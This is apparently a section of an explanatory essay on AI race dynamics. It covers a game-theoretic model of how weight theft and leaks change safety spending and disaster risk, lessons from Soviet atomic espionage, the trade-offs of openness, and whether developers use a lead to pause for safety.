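### What happens if someone steals capability?

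The model covers what teams know about each other, but stealing weights also makes the thief better at building AI. We can extend the public-information case to include this. Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.5, its rival has 0.7, and enmity is 1. The gap is 0.8, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20%. The table shows what happens if a theft halves the gap, or if the leader only thinks a theft has halved it.

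| Situation | Real gap | Leader's safety | Winner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | 0.8 | 0.8 | Leader | 20% |
| Theft that both teams know about | 0.4 | 0.4 | Leader | 60% |
| Theft that the leader doesn't notice | 0.4 | 0.8 | Thief | Just over 60% |
| No theft, but the leader believes there was one | 0.8 | 0.4 | Leader | 60% |

In the third case, the leader stays careful, and the thief wins by cutting its safety to just under 0.4. The last case, a false alarm, is as dangerous as the theft that both teams know about. If these cases are realistic, a developer that wrongly concluded its weights had been stolen could do as much harm by rushing as a real theft would.

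These numbers probably exaggerate the effect of one stolen file, because capability in the model means the ability to build the next AI, which also takes chips, data and experienced staff. A thief could use a stolen AI to help with research or to train its own models, but it wouldn't get the chips, data or staff. AI 2027's *Security Forecast* distinguishes protecting weights from protecting "algorithmic secrets", the ideas and methods that make training work. Stolen methods could help a rival keep up for longer than the one large jump it gets from stolen weights.

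A public leak could also bring in more competitors. With µ at 2 and enmity at 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 0% to 60% with no information, and from 42% to 67% with public information. In practice, few people who downloaded a leaked model would have enough computing power to enter the race. The rest could still misuse the model, but they wouldn't put much pressure on the leader.

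### How realistic is the model?

In the model, a team with even a tiny advantage is certain to win, so two teams that are nearly equal have a strong reason to cut corners. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider this too extreme, because luck and different research choices also affect who finishes first. In their two-team version, an advantage only makes winning more likely. Teams gain less from cutting corners when a small advantage has less effect on who wins.

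The result about information changes when small advantages are less decisive. Public information is then often safer than private information, because teams that discover they are far apart compete less. The published version, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, also finds that races are usually more dangerous when small leads are decisive. So the danger of knowing a rival's capability depends on how decisive a small lead is, which nobody can measure for AI.

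Emery and his colleagues also model a race in which the losing team can cause a disaster. This makes the race more dangerous, partly because the loser tends to be a weak team that has skimped on precautions, and partly because each team relies on the other's precautions instead of taking its own. This version also fits a leak better than the original model, because someone with a stolen copy could do serious harm without overtaking the developer.

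A theft that narrows the gap between competitors may make a desperate rival more careful. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that when competitors are only moderately hostile, the one behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up, so a theft that let it catch up would be dangerous. But if the competitors are very hostile and one is far behind, a big risk may be its only chance of winning, and a theft that brought it closer could make that risk unnecessary. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay that applies the history of atomic spying to AI, accepts this possibility but argues that spying would usually do more harm by making the competitors more hostile.

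A reader commenting on the essay objects to the lead-time argument because a developer can slow down only if it knows it is ahead. If every project kept its progress secret and nobody could spy, a cautious developer might assume that its rivals were at least as advanced and spend as little on safety as it could. Public releases and shared test results give developers some idea of where they stand without giving anyone the weights, but they reveal less about models that companies keep for internal use.

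### What openness can do for safety

Openness can make development more careful by letting outsiders find mistakes. Bostrom suggests that outside criticism may help safety work more than it helps other AI research. A developer soon finds out if its model can't write good code, but can believe for a long time that a dangerous model is safe. Outsiders are also less invested in the project's success. Most of the fine-tuning and tamper-resistance experiments described earlier used open-weight models, because outsiders could not have done them on a closed model.

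Developers can be open in some ways without releasing the weights. Bostrom thought that sharing safety methods was clearly good, and that openness about goals and governance was generally welcome. If competitors expect to share in the benefits whoever wins, they have less reason to rush. But a developer gives them little reassurance if it promises to share its work and then stops when the work becomes valuable.

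Openness also makes it harder for one company or government to control the most powerful AI. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI, arguing that the best protection against misuse was for as many people as possible to have AI. The concern is serious because keeping weights secure also keeps power with whoever holds them. Bostrom was less sure that having many AI systems would help to control them, because systems based on the same design could share the same flaw. Copies of a leaked model would have this problem because they share a design.

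Wide access helps defenders when they can act faster than attackers. Hendrycks and his co-authors think this may be true for software such as the Chrome browser, which gets frequent updates. But water and power systems can go years without a fix, and it takes much longer to develop a treatment for an engineered disease than to release it. Hendrycks and his co-authors would allow wide access to technology that mainly helps defenders, but restrict technology that mainly helps attackers do catastrophic harm.

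A developer can also help defenders first, as Anthropic did by giving selected companies early access to Mythos Preview, but this works only while the developer has a lead.

Secrecy could also slow safety work because it limits who can review a model, and according to the essay on nuclear espionage, secrecy rules tend to last a long time. Strict background checks can also drive talented people to competitors. During the Cold War, the United States deported the aerospace engineer Qian Xuesen over unproven accusations of spying, and he went on to build missiles for China. A double-digit percentage of researchers at most US AI companies are Chinese nationals, according to Hendrycks and his co-authors. This is one reason they call it implausible to make AI companies secure against a superpower. They would settle for stopping terrorists and insiders who want to release weights for ideological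 reasons, because they think public release of a model that can help make weapons could be far worse than theft by a rival government.

A leak of an older model would remove little of anyone's lead, because people can already get open-weight models that are only months behind the best closed ones. A leak is also not a good substitute for releasing a model deliberately, since a leaked file comes without documentation and many reputable researchers would hesitate to use it.

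### What atomic spying saved the Soviet Union

The best-known theft of a dangerous technology saved the thief a few years. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949, four years after the first American test. Spies, who made up less than 0.1% of the people working on the American project, had given the Soviets about 10,000 pages of technical material. Two of them independently provided the design of the plutonium bomb, which assured Soviet leaders that the design was not a trick. Soviet scientists copied it for their first test.

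The essay on nuclear espionage cites the historian David Holloway's estimate that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the stolen information. If so, spying saved two or three years and shortened the American monopoly by at least a third. Another historian, Michael Gordin, doubts that it saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked the stolen material so laboriously, though he agrees that it greatly reduced their uncertainty. The essay considers Holloway's estimate more plausible, because checking a design is usually easier than inventing one, but still a subjective guess.

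The United States also published a lot itself. In August 1945, five days after bombing Hiroshima, it released the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had made the bomb. The report left out important details, but Soviet engineers could learn from it which problems they needed to solve and which methods might work. The stolen material then filled some of the gaps, so it is hard to separate the effects of the spying from those of the publication.

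Stealing model weights differs from stealing a bomb design in several ways. Someone who stole a bomb design still needed reactors, plutonium and thousands of workers. Stolen weights are a finished product that the thief can copy and run on a rented server. But engineers can learn how a bomb works from its design, and they learn much less from a file of weights about how to train the next model. In this respect, the atomic spies were more like people who steal a developer's research methods than people who steal weights.

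The essay argues that espionage will matter less if progress in AI comes mainly from using more computing power, because there will be fewer secret ideas to steal. That is true of ideas, but stealing weights would matter more, because the more computing power a model takes to train, the more a thief saves by copying it.

Espionage can also get around controls on physical materials. The Western Allies tried to corner the world's supply of high-quality uranium ore, but the stolen plutonium design gave the Soviet Union a route that worked with poorer ore. Limits on chip exports have a similar weakness. A country with few advanced chips could use them to run a stolen model instead of training its own, although it would need more chips to train a successor.

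An AI thief may gain only months, and the stolen model may be out of date within a year. The whole gap between American and Chinese AI companies today is less than three years. A gain of a few months could still matter a great deal if it came just before a major advance.

Atomic spying also damaged trust. The discovery in 1946 that the physicist Alan Nunn May had spied for the Soviet Union may have made governments less likely to put nuclear weapons under international control. In the racing model, more hostility can raise the risk of disaster and never lowers it, even if nobody's capability changes. Theft of AI weights could likewise make it harder for the United States and China to agree on limits, even if the thief never used them.

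### Would developers use a lead for safety?

The lead-time argument assumes that a developer with time to spare would spend some of it on safety. The Manhattan Project, which built the American bomb, gives this assumption limited support. Its leaders pressed ahead partly because they didn't know how far Germany's bomb program had got. But Emery and his colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

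OpenAI's 11-day pause in September 2026 and Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks show that companies can slow down even in a close race. In Bostrom's example, by contrast, close competition completely removes that option.

The pauses were short, though. If American models are 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, as Anthropic's Dario Amodei estimates, six weeks is about 12–23% of that lead, and 11 days is about 3–6%. OpenAI paused only after an incident. Anthropic did not wait for one, but Amodei judged the length of its delay by how close competitors were, which suggests that companies with longer leads would be willing to wait longer.

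If a developer spends a fixed share of its lead on safety, a leak costs

lost safety time = share spent on safety × lead removed by the leak

If a developer would spend 20% of its lead on safety work, a leak that removes five months of that lead also removes one month of safety work. Even a serious leak wouldn't reduce safety work at a developer that would spend none of its lead on it. The loss could be much greater if an important safety measure takes a fixed amount of time. For example, a leak that cut an eight-month lead to three months would leave too little time for Bostrom's six months of control work.

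A theft may not change which competitor is closest to the developer. Suppose one American company is two months behind Anthropic and a Chinese company is nine months behind. If a theft brings the Chinese company to within three months, the American company is still the closest, so Anthropic may have almost as much room to slow down as before. The theft would matter more if it put the Chinese company first, or if the US government responded by pressing American developers to go faster.

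Past leaks are weak evidence on whether leaks make development less careful. Meta openly released Llama 2 a few months after LLaMA leaked. It may have given up on controlling access, but it might have released the model anyway. The models leaked so far were also too weak for losing a lead over competitors to create much danger.

Anthropic's delay is the clearest case of a developer becoming more careful because of security concerns. Such a delay makes sense while the developer has a lead and believes better security can protect it. After a rival gets a copy, a delay can still protect future models, but it can't recover the lost lead.
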